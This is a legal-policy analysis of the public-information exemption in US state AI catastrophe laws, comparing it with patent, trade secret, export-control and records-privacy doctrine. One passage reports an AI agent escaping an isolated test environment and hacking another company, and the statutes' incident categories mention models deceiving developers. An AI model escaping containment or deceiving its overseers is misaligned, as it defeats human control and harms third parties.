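# The exemption for publicly accessible information in AI catastrophe laws, and the gap between expert synthesis and ordinary access

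## AI catastrophe laws and the clause on public information

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law about catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems. The laws apply to only a few companies and concern events on the scale of a nerve-gas attack or a billion-dollar cyberattack. All three contain a clause that exempts risk from information the public can already get elsewhere. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a differently worded version of the same clause.

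If a chatbot repeats a paragraph from an encyclopedia and somebody misuses it, there seems little point in holding the chatbot's developer to account, because the encyclopedia would have served just as well. That is the reason for this public-information exemption. The statutes do not settle whether it also covers answers that no encyclopedia contains, but that a trained specialist could put together from published sources and most other people could not. The question matters most for biological weapons, because so much of the relevant science is in print.

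### Which models and which harms

The enacted laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only a handful of models were over that threshold when Illinois passed its law in 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold, but a "covered model" also had to cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million if a developer made it by heavily fine-tuning an existing covered model.

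The harm that SB 1047 targeted had the name "critical harm". In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) the term took in four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
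- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not put a number on "mass casualties".

Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one of the same four kinds of weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful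 human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The bill omits the earlier bill's catch-all for comparable harms.

New York and Illinois adopted this definition almost word for word. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, marks the New York and California versions as identical in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same three kinds of conduct and includes the same exemption.

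The list of harms also determines where the exemption matters. The exemption applies to information that a model outputs. It doesn't cover a model's actions, such as breaking into a power company's network on its own or copying itself out of its developer's reach, even if a textbook describes the technique. When a model helps someone with a weapon, however, it usually does so by giving them information. Under SB 1047 the exemption would also have mattered for cyberattacks, because the bill counted precise instructions to a human attacker. SB 53 counts only cyberattacks that the model conducts without meaningful oversight. In the enacted laws, the exemption therefore matters mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which largely explains why biosecurity specialists care about it most.

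### An exception inside a definition

In all of these laws, the exemption is part of the definition of the harm itself, rather than a defence for developers to raise in court or an exception to one particular duty. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" and then listed what the term excluded, starting with harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. SB 53 has the same layout. Its first exclusion covers information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" outside the output of a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size). The next two cover lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

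The placement has large consequences, because the defined term turns up all over the statute. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model answers a certain class of questions about toxins, and the company concludes that the same material is public in substantially similar form. Any risk from those answers is then not a catastrophic risk, however many people it might threaten. The company's "frontier AI framework", the safety plan that a large developer must publish and follow, need not deal with it, since the law defines such a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. Nor does it have to appear in the risk assessments that the company summarises when it releases a model, or in the summaries about internal use that go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not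 reach it either. Even the whistleblower protection shrinks a little: one of its two grounds is a belief that the company's activities pose a substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". (The other ground, a belief that the company has broken the law, stays open.)

The developer makes this judgement first, and SB 53 sets no procedure for it. Gluck points out that neither the California nor the New York law explicitly requires any specific test.

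Some duties apply despite the public-information exemption because they do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report four types of "critical safety incident". Only two refer to catastrophic risk: harm from such a risk coming true, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk. The other two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A company could not use the exemption to avoid reporting either of these.

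### Liability in the vetoed bill, disclosure in the enacted laws

Before training a covered model, SB 1047 would have required a developer to build in the ability to shut it down, protect it against theft and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, as the bill defined it, and take reasonable care to prevent that harm, a standard like the one courts apply in negligence cases. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

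The California Legislature let the Attorney General sue over violations and seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million cost threshold, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The exemption could have decided such a suit, because if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information elsewhere, the harm was not a critical harm and the duty of care did not cover it.

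In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. His reasons for the veto did not concern the exemption. SB 53 nevertheless kept the computing threshold, but it dropped the duty of care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a light-touch measure based on transparency. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no particular standard for how well they must manage them.

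The penalty section of SB 53 fines large developers for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from their own framework. It does not fine them for a catastrophe itself. A company that publishes an honest framework, follows it and reports on time has complied, even if its model later contributes to a catastrophe.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) |
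|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, later amended; enforcement from January 2027 | Enacted 2026; frameworks and audits due from January 2028 |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty on a developer | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

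New York's law was tougher at first. The amendment lowered its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records, and moved the law closer to California's. Illinois went somewhat further than either by adding audits, but its auditors check whether the developer has complied with the statute, so the audit relies on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exemption for publicly accessible information.

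In the enacted laws, then, the exemption narrows what developers must assess, publish and report. It does not shield them from being sued. SB 53 leaves all rights and remedies under existing law in place, and so do the Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. People harmed with the help of a chatbot could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and nothing in these statutes would oblige the court to throw it out because the information was public. (A court might well care about that fact for its own reasons, when it asks what caused the harm.)

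A developer can be sued over an event that falls outside an AI catastrophe law's definitions and so goes unreported under that law. This happened in California in 2026, though the case did not involve public information. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident anyway. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them.

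### Why almost everything a model says has a public ancestor

AI models learn largely from public text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. A careful search could therefore find something published that resembles nearly any sentence a model produces about chemistry or biology. Either extreme reading of the exemption gives a result the drafters do not seem to have wanted. If such a resemblance is enough, the exemption covers most of the weapons category and developers have little to report. But if even the smallest rearrangement of public material counts as new, the exemption covers almost nothing, and developers have to treat a paraphrased textbook as a possible catastrophe.

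It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot's answer is publicly accessible information, because the answer may appear nowhere even if every fact in it is public. If someone asks a harmless question like the melting point of beeswax, the chatbot adds only convenience, because many web pages give it. But if someone asks an equally harmless question about which coating would best protect a painted limestone statue on a wet, salty coast, no page has the answer. A conservator would have to read papers on how salt moves through limestone, which resins turn yellow, and which treatments looked fine for two winters and then peeled, even though some of those papers contradict each other and a few are wrong.

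In the second case, the conservator is doing synthesis, which means selecting and combining information from several sources into something that no single source states. Synthesis includes judging which sources to leave out, and this is often the part that takes training.

Whether a chatbot's answer makes a practical difference is a separate question. That difference is usually called uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. If 40 percent of novices choose a suitable coating with a search engine and 70 percent do so with a chatbot, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

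Synthesis and uplift can occur separately. A chatbot might assemble a brilliant recommendation that a novice cannot carry out, which is synthesis with hardly any uplift. It might also explain a single public page step by step to a reader who would otherwise have given up, which could provide considerable uplift without any synthesis. SB 53 uses neither word. Its exemption depends on whether the information is public in a substantially similar form, and a developer, regulator or judge applying that test to the statue question must first decide whether "the information" means the separate facts or the finished recommendation.

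## How the wording changed between 2024 and 2026

In March 2024, SB 1047's test was whether a harm would be much harder to cause without the model. The bill did not yet have a rule about public information. California legislators replaced that test in June, tightened the replacement in August, and wrote a different one for SB 53 a year later. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's version, and a bill in Congress repeats it with an addition.

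| Text | Date | Left out of the definition | Sources that do not count as public | What the definition still catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early Senate text | March 20, 2024 | Harms not "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Does not arise | Any kind of help that makes a listed harm much easier |
| SB 1047, Assembly committee text | June 18, 2024 | Harms from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" | None | Information that nobody has published |
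| SB 1047 as passed | August 29, 2024 | Harms from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | Covered models and their derivatives | Unpublished information, and published information beyond an ordinary person's reasonable reach |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 29, 2025 | Risks from information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" | All foundation models | Information with no close public counterpart |
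| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Signed March 27, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House draft) | July 22, 2026 | Same as SB 53, plus any weapons assistance that is publicly available | All foundation models, but only in the clause taken from SB 53 | Weapons assistance that is not publicly available and has no close public counterpart |

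### Harder without the model

The earliest wording appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood on March 20. Under that version, a covered model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model.

This was a test of uplift. The baseline was everything except covered models, including the internet, libraries, smaller AI models and hired experts. The origin of the information made no difference, so nobody had to search for a document that matched it. If a covered model explained a published paper to a novice who could not have understood it alone, the help counted as long as the harm would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. An unpublished fact that saved an attacker only an afternoon probably did not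 count.

The definition did not specify whose difficulty mattered. A model may greatly help someone who last studied biology at school even if it is little use to a professor of virology.

The timing was a more immediate problem, because a developer had to decide before training a covered model whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. That meant predicting how much easier a model that did not yet exist would make a mass-casualty attack. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a company cannot test a model that it has not trained. This was somewhat overstated, since the March text still allowed a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability to train its model if it put safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained.

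### Anything published, anywhere

The Chamber's complaint appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on June 18. The committee abolished the advance certification and merged "hazardous capability" into "critical harm". It also removed the difficulty test, which it thought too broad an escape. Its example was a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not cover the robot, the committee reasoned, because its creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. (A stabbing spree would hardly have reached the bill's $500 million threshold, but the same reasoning could excuse a larger harm that people already know how to cause by other means.)

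Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and its sponsors said they meant the difficulty test to cover only information that a model could provide but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore wrote an exclusion for harms from information that a covered model outputs "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". Harms from a robot's actions were no longer exempt, because those actions are not information.

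The committee described this as narrowing the exemption. The change did narrow it for a model's actions, but widened it for published science. Under the March test, a developer was responsible for a model that made an obscure paper usable, if this made a weapon significantly easier to build. Under the June wording, the developer was not responsible, because the paper was publicly accessible. Wiener and the sponsors had spoken of information that people could *easily* find, but the new text did not require the information to be easy to find.

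The committee called its own solution imperfect for two reasons. First, Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and a model that repeats dangerous material from a protected website would in effect inherit that protection. Second, information found online might have come from another advanced AI system, so one developer's model could make information "public" for other developers' models. Wiener promised to keep working with the committee on "a narrow exemption" for information that models produce.

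### The ordinary person and the virology papers

The exemption that the California Legislature passed at the end of August added three conditions. The information now had to be *reasonably* accessible, accessible *by an ordinary person*, and from sources other than a covered model or a derivative of one. The last condition addressed most of the committee's concern about AI-generated information. The Section 230 problem remained, but it mattered less because a post on an obscure forum no longer qualified merely by being online.

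Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he wrote that the exemption would cover only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get, not information that only people with highly specialised skills could obtain. He said the amendment was meant to make clear, for example, that "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to assemble and release a bioweapon would be a critical harm.

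The new wording changed the exemption's scope, although Calvin presented it as a clarification. Under the June wording, a published virology paper was exempt however few people could find or understand it. His example is good evidence of what the sponsors wanted but weaker evidence of how a court would have read the bill, because neither the example nor the word "synthesis" appears in the text legislators voted on. The text also does not specify whether a paper that anyone can download but few can understand is accessible to an ordinary person.

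In August, the idea behind the March test returned elsewhere in the bill. The bill now covered only harms that a model "caused or materially enabled", and it expressly excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of an attacker who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one. The developer would not be liable if its model did not help and the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. A harm from a model's answers therefore counted only if the information was beyond an ordinary person's reasonable reach and the model had made a material difference to the harm.

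The pressure for the ordinary-person wording does not seem to have come from industry. Many of the August amendments match requests in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a July 23 letter from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators removed a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, dropped a rule on uniform pricing, removed references to perjury and exempted cheaper fine-tuning, among other changes. All four appear in Calvin's overview. On the definition of critical harm, Anthropic asked legislators to exclude US military and intelligence operations and to remove the "vague catch-all" covering comparable harms. Legislators did neither in 2024, although SB 53 later excluded lawful federal activity and had no catch-all.

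The letter contains no request about public information, and Anthropic's argument for holding developers liable did not depend on where information came from. The company wrote that a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, whereas developers can in principle train AI systems to avoid destructive behaviour. The ordinary-person test more likely came from Wiener's promise to the Assembly committee in June. The test broadened the bill's coverage, while most of the other amendments loosened it.

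### A different test in SB 53

After the veto, Wiener's next bill had no public-information exemption for most of its passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a July 16 hearing, lists none in its summary of the bill's definitions. "Catastrophic risk" then meant a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, involving a "dangerous capability". One such capability was expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was the ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, so the bill still covered a model that advised a human hacker.

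The September 5 version included the exemption and no longer covered mere assistance with a cyberattack. In its analysis for a September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exemption among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

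The committee did not name the opponent who asked for the exemption. It quoted at length from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In the quoted passages, the groups object to the focus on large developers, the treatment of companies that modify other people's models, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but do not mention public information. They may still have asked for the exemption earlier. The letter responds to the September 5 text and thanks Wiener for recent improvements, and the groups would have had no reason to raise the exemption again if they had already won it.

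The exemption fits an idea that was already shaping the bill. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts to advise on frontier models. According to the committee, the group recommended that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines. Excluding information people can get without AI is one way to put that recommendation into law.

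SB 53's wording differs from the August 2024 text in several ways, and they do not all favour developers:

- The ordinary person has gone, and so has "reasonably". A single paper in a specialist journal can count as publicly accessible even if only a specialist would know to look for it. On this point SB 53 is closer to the flat wording of June 2024.
- The public version must exist "in a substantially similar form". None of the SB 1047 texts had a condition about form. Under SB 53 a developer has to compare the model's answer with a public source, and cannot rely on the bare fact that the subject is in print.
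- No foundation model counts as a source. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models, which were large and expensive, so a developer could have argued that a small, free model gave the same answer. SB 53 closes off that argument, because a small general-purpose model is a foundation model too.

The weapons category in SB 53's definition still requires "expert-level assistance" from the model. The exemption that follows does not mention how skilled a person must be to find or use the public version of the information.

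The committee did have synthesis in mind, since it wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model "can synthesize that information and guide a user" in making a new one. It gave this as a reason for including weapons in the definition of catastrophic risk, and did not connect it with the exemption. When the committee listed the September changes, it paraphrased the exemption as covering information in "substantially the same form" as a public source, which would exempt a little less than the actual wording, "substantially similar", does. The legislative history therefore does not settle how the exemption treats synthesis.

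Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, according to Plural Policy (2025), a website that tracks legislation. It has been in force since January 2026.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature had already passed its RAISE bill when the exemption appeared in SB 53. The two measures did not yet match. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), published in October, described California's definition of catastrophic risk as wider than New York's. (TFAIA is short for SB 53's formal title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.)

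Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE bill on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) records. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article that Hochul had signed in December and replaced it with a new one. The new article contains the exemption from California's SB 53 word for word. It defines sixteen terms, including "person" and "property", but does not define "publicly accessible" or "substantially similar form".

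New York also added a provision that nothing in the act prevents a large developer from arguing that another person, company or factor may be responsible for a harm. A developer could use this to blame the attacker, or whoever published a protocol, even if the model's answer fell outside the exemption. The provision does not require a court to accept that argument.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect at the start of 2027, when New York's enforcement also begins. From then on, three states will have the SB 53 wording in force, and none will have the ordinary-person test.

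The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in a draft dated July 22 and sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, includes SB 53's exemption almost verbatim. The draft also adds public availability to its list of harms. The state laws cover a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. The draft replaces that phrase with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list.

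Dropping "expert-level" widens the category, since even basic help would count if the public could not get it elsewhere. But the new phrase could also make the category much narrower, because it does not require the public version to be in a similar form and does not rule out other AI models as sources. A developer could argue that assistance is publicly available if a rival's free chatbot gives it to anyone who asks, an argument that the clause taken from SB 53 excludes. One could reasonably reply that "assistance" suggests help fitted to one person's problem, which does not exist in public until somebody provides it. The draft does not define the word, so both readings are possible.

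The definition would also matter more under the draft than it does in the states. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In doing so, they would leave out any risk that the exemption removes from the definition but still count all the model's benefits.

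Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it had not become law by early December and would not override stronger state laws.

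## What it means for information to be publicly accessible

SB 53's exemption depends on whether information is "publicly accessible", but the statute does not specify who must have access or what that person must be able to do with the information. Judges and regulators have faced the same two questions in older areas of law, from patents to criminal records, and their answers vary because the laws have different purposes.

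### One thesis, five kinds of access

Suppose that in 1988 a student in Portugal wrote a master's thesis on how salt moves through painted limestone and which coatings slow it down. The university library put one bound copy on an open shelf and never entered it in the catalogue. "Publicly accessible" could mean any of five things here:

- Somebody has published it. Any visitor can take the thesis off the shelf, so in this sense it has been public since 1988.
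- A searcher can find it. A conservator in Boston with exactly this problem would probably never learn that the thesis exists.
- A reader can obtain it. Even if the conservator hears about it, she has to travel to Portugal or pay for a scan, and then pay for a translation. A journal's paywall is the same kind of barrier.
- A reader can understand it. The thesis consists mostly of diffusion equations and tables of pore sizes, which mean little to someone without training in materials science.
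- A reader can act on it. Brushing a coating onto crumbling stone takes tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in writing.

These don't always come in order. A house painter could follow a clear recipe in the thesis without understanding the chemistry. But someone who can't find a document usually can't do anything else with it.

A chatbot can change everything on this list except the first item. If a scan of the thesis ended up in its training data, it might explain the main finding and the equations in English to someone who has never heard of the author. It could also coach that person through the repair, though they would still need a steady hand. If "publicly accessible" only means published, none of this help counts, because the thesis was already published.

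### Patents and the skilled searcher

An inventor cannot patent something that an earlier publication describes, so patent courts often have to decide whether an obscure document was public. Several of the best-known cases involve theses.

*In Re Marshall W. Cronyn* (1989) is a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases. A chemistry professor at Reed College had applied for a patent on a compound that might help treat cancer. Three undergraduates in his laboratory had already described the compound in their theses. Anyone could read the theses in two college libraries, but the libraries listed them only on cards filed by the student's name. The chemistry department kept its roughly 450 cards in a shoebox. Some titles in the collection, such as "Close to the Edge" and "Easy Come, Easy Go", didn't indicate what the thesis was about.

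The Patent Office's appeals board thought a reasonably diligent researcher would have found the three theses. The court reversed the decision because the theses were indexed by student name, which has nothing to do with a thesis's subject, so nobody searching by subject would have found them. One judge dissented, arguing that a thesis on an open library shelf is public even if the index is poor.

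Under the general rule in the USPTO's manual for patent examiners, *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art* (2024), a document is publicly accessible if people "interested and ordinarily skilled in the subject matter" could locate it with reasonable diligence. Nobody has to prove that anyone read it.

Information doesn't have to be online to be publicly accessible, and being online isn't always enough. The manual describes a 2018 case about a technical report on a website that listed reports only by author or year and had an unreliable keyword search. The court held that the report was not publicly accessible because a skilled person might have had to skim hundreds of titles to find it. In another case, fourteen slides pasted onto poster boards were publicly accessible, although they were displayed for only about three days at two industry events.

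Patent law also considers what a reader can do with the document. Under the Federal Circuit's *In re Hall* (1986), a person in the field must be able to make the invention from the document "without further research or experimentation". Obtaining a copy matters less. In the case reviewed in the Federal Circuit's *In re Lister* (2009), readers could not get copies of a manuscript, but the appeals board reasoned that a skilled person could understand the idea and remember it after one reading.

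By these standards, the limestone thesis is not public while it is uncatalogued. It would probably become public once a librarian indexed it by subject, even though most people still couldn't understand it.

The skilled reader suits patent law because the people who would use an invention are mostly people in the trade. The rule is meant to stop an inventor from taking back what was "already in the possession of the public". People who might misuse a chatbot's answer may have no training, and the worry is partly that the chatbot makes up for that. A challenger who wants to defeat a patent with an old document also bears the burden of proving that the document was public, whereas under SB 53 the developer, which benefits if the information is public, makes the first judgement.

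### Trade secrets and the meaning of "the public"

Almost every US state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. Under the act, information is not a trade secret if it is "readily ascertainable by proper means" by people who could profit from it. According to the act's official comments, this includes anything available in trade journals or reference books. Information can fail this test even if the general public doesn't know it. For example, a method of casting metal is not a trade secret if foundries know it.

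*Amoco Production Co. v. Laird*, decided by the Supreme Court of Indiana in 1993, is the leading case on how easy information must be to obtain before it counts as "readily ascertainable". Amoco's geologists started with published government surveys, narrowed 24 possible oil sites to four, and paid $150,000 for an aerial radar survey. An Amoco geologist who expected the company to ignore the results circled the most promising places on a page from a road atlas and faxed it to William Laird, an oil prospector he knew. Laird was in Indiana within nine days, hired a dowser to refine the boundaries, and bought drilling leases.

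Laird argued that the information was readily ascertainable because he could have afforded to locate the oil himself, but the court disagreed. Graves (2025), a trade secrets lawyer, explains in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?* that under the Indiana ruling, information can qualify as a secret if duplicating it would take "a substantial investment of time, expense, or effort". Other courts have drawn the line in different places, and Graves finds that few have defined the standard at all. California left the requirement out of its version of the act, and Graves calls the resulting case law muddled, so a California judge interpreting SB 53 would find little help in it.

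The closest precedent for the dispute over AI is a criminal case, the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Matthew R. Lange* (2002). Lange had stolen the engineering data for aircraft parts, including brakes, from his former employer and offered them on the internet for $100,000. Federal law at the time defined a trade secret as information not readily ascertainable by "the public", without saying which public it meant. Lange argued that anyone could buy a part, take it apart and measure it. The prosecutor replied that ordinary people can't reverse-engineer an aircraft brake, a part whose testing involves stopping a spinning 60-ton wheel.

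Judge Easterbrook, writing for the court, doubted that "the public" should mean the general public. Chemists have known Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of gas, since 1909, but most other people don't know it. If the test were what ordinary people know, someone might claim this constant as a trade secret. Anyone can look the number up in a handbook, but Easterbrook wrote that people can get at difficult material this way only by relying on experts, so treating the handbook as public access credits the ordinary person with an expert's abilities. He suggested reading "the public" as the people who could make economic use of the information. The court did not have to choose between the two readings, because the stolen data included test results and manufacturing details that competitors could not easily get either.

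Judge Ripple agreed with the outcome but thought the court should not have discussed the question. Congress had used the model act as a guide but deliberately written "the public" instead of the act's longer phrase, and Ripple saw no reason to read that phrase back in. Congress settled the matter in 2016 by replacing "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information (United States Code, *§1839. Definitions*, 2021).

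The two sides in *Lange* had the same incentives that a regulator and an AI developer would have under SB 53. The prosecutor wanted the test to be what an ordinary reader could access, because less information would then count as accessible and more as secret. A state attorney general enforcing the law would want the same test because it would keep more risks inside the definition of catastrophic risk, while a developer would prefer a test based on what a specialist could access.

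Trade secret law is still an imperfect guide. It protects a company's investment from rivals who might copy it, so judges measure accessibility by what a competitor would have to spend. That standard might fit a government weapons programme with the resources of a well-funded competitor, but it doesn't fit a lone attacker.

AI is also making the test less stable. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that courts are now considering whether information can remain a trade secret if AI can recreate it in seconds. Written Description (2025), a legal blog, treats whether a secret that AI can discover has become readily ascertainable as an open question. John Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), expects AI to make more information so easy to obtain that it can't be protected as a trade secret.

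The exemption in SB 53 could drift in a similar way. Under the statute, a foundation model's output does not count as a public source, but the statute does not address AI systems that help people search. If such a system leads someone to a forgotten thesis, the source is still the thesis, so a developer could argue that the thesis has become accessible because AI has made it easy to find.

### Export controls and the open shelf

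The US government restricts the export of certain sensitive technology, but not technology that is already published. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology as published once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This can happen through a public website, an open conference, a library or a subscription that anyone can buy. Even a manuscript submitted to a journal's reviewers is exempt if the author intends to make it public.

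This rule requires no skill from the reader and hardly any effort from the publisher. The limestone thesis would apparently qualify from its first day on the shelf, since the regulation includes libraries open to the public and does not mention catalogues. The theses at Reed College would have been public for export purposes but not for patent purposes.

An older version of the regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published information and software*, came closer to identifying a reader. It referred to information "generally accessible to the interested public", which could mean people in a particular scientific field, and it generally required a price no higher than the cost of reproduction and distribution. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) addressed whether a company that sold databases to specialists needed an export licence. Technology priced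 above the limit was still free of the controls if a public library held it. The present wording, from 2016, has no price limit for subscriptions.

Of the older laws discussed here, export control is the closest in subject to the AI laws, because it also deals with dangerous technology. A developer could reasonably point out that even export control exempts published information. But export controls are often aimed at foreign companies and governments with their own engineers. Once a paper is in an open library, those engineers can read it, so requiring a licence to send it abroad achieves little. That reasoning is weaker for readers who could not have used the paper without help.

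The regulation also has an exception that depends on what people can do with the information. Computer files for making a gun remain controlled even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to use in a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Making the same part from a drawing takes a machinist's skill, much of which a machine-ready file makes unnecessary. The exception is narrow, but it shows that regulators have sometimes kept controls on published information when its form removes the need for skill.

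### Scattered records and "practical obscurity"

In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, a case about information that anyone could understand but few people would ever find. A CBS journalist and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company allegedly had ties to organised crime. They relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records but allows agencies to withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to invade someone's privacy without justification.

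The journalists argued that arrests and convictions are already matters of public record, so Medico had almost no privacy left to protect. The court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse". The government had called the first situation "practical obscurity". The court added that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the facts if they had been freely available.

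The decision treats the work of searching as a barrier, even when every record is open to the public. It also gives no weight to the requester's skill at finding information. The CBS journalist had the same rights as a neighbour or a prospective employer.

The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, later took a similar approach to a database of life insurance quotes. Proskauer's *Wholesale scraping of public data may be trade secret misappropriation* (2020) explains that looking up individual quotes on the owner's website was generally fair, but copying much of the database automatically might not be. In 2024 the court upheld a ruling against competitors who had collected millions of quotes this way, according to Proskauer's *Court rules that scraping of public data by competitor constitutes trade secret*.

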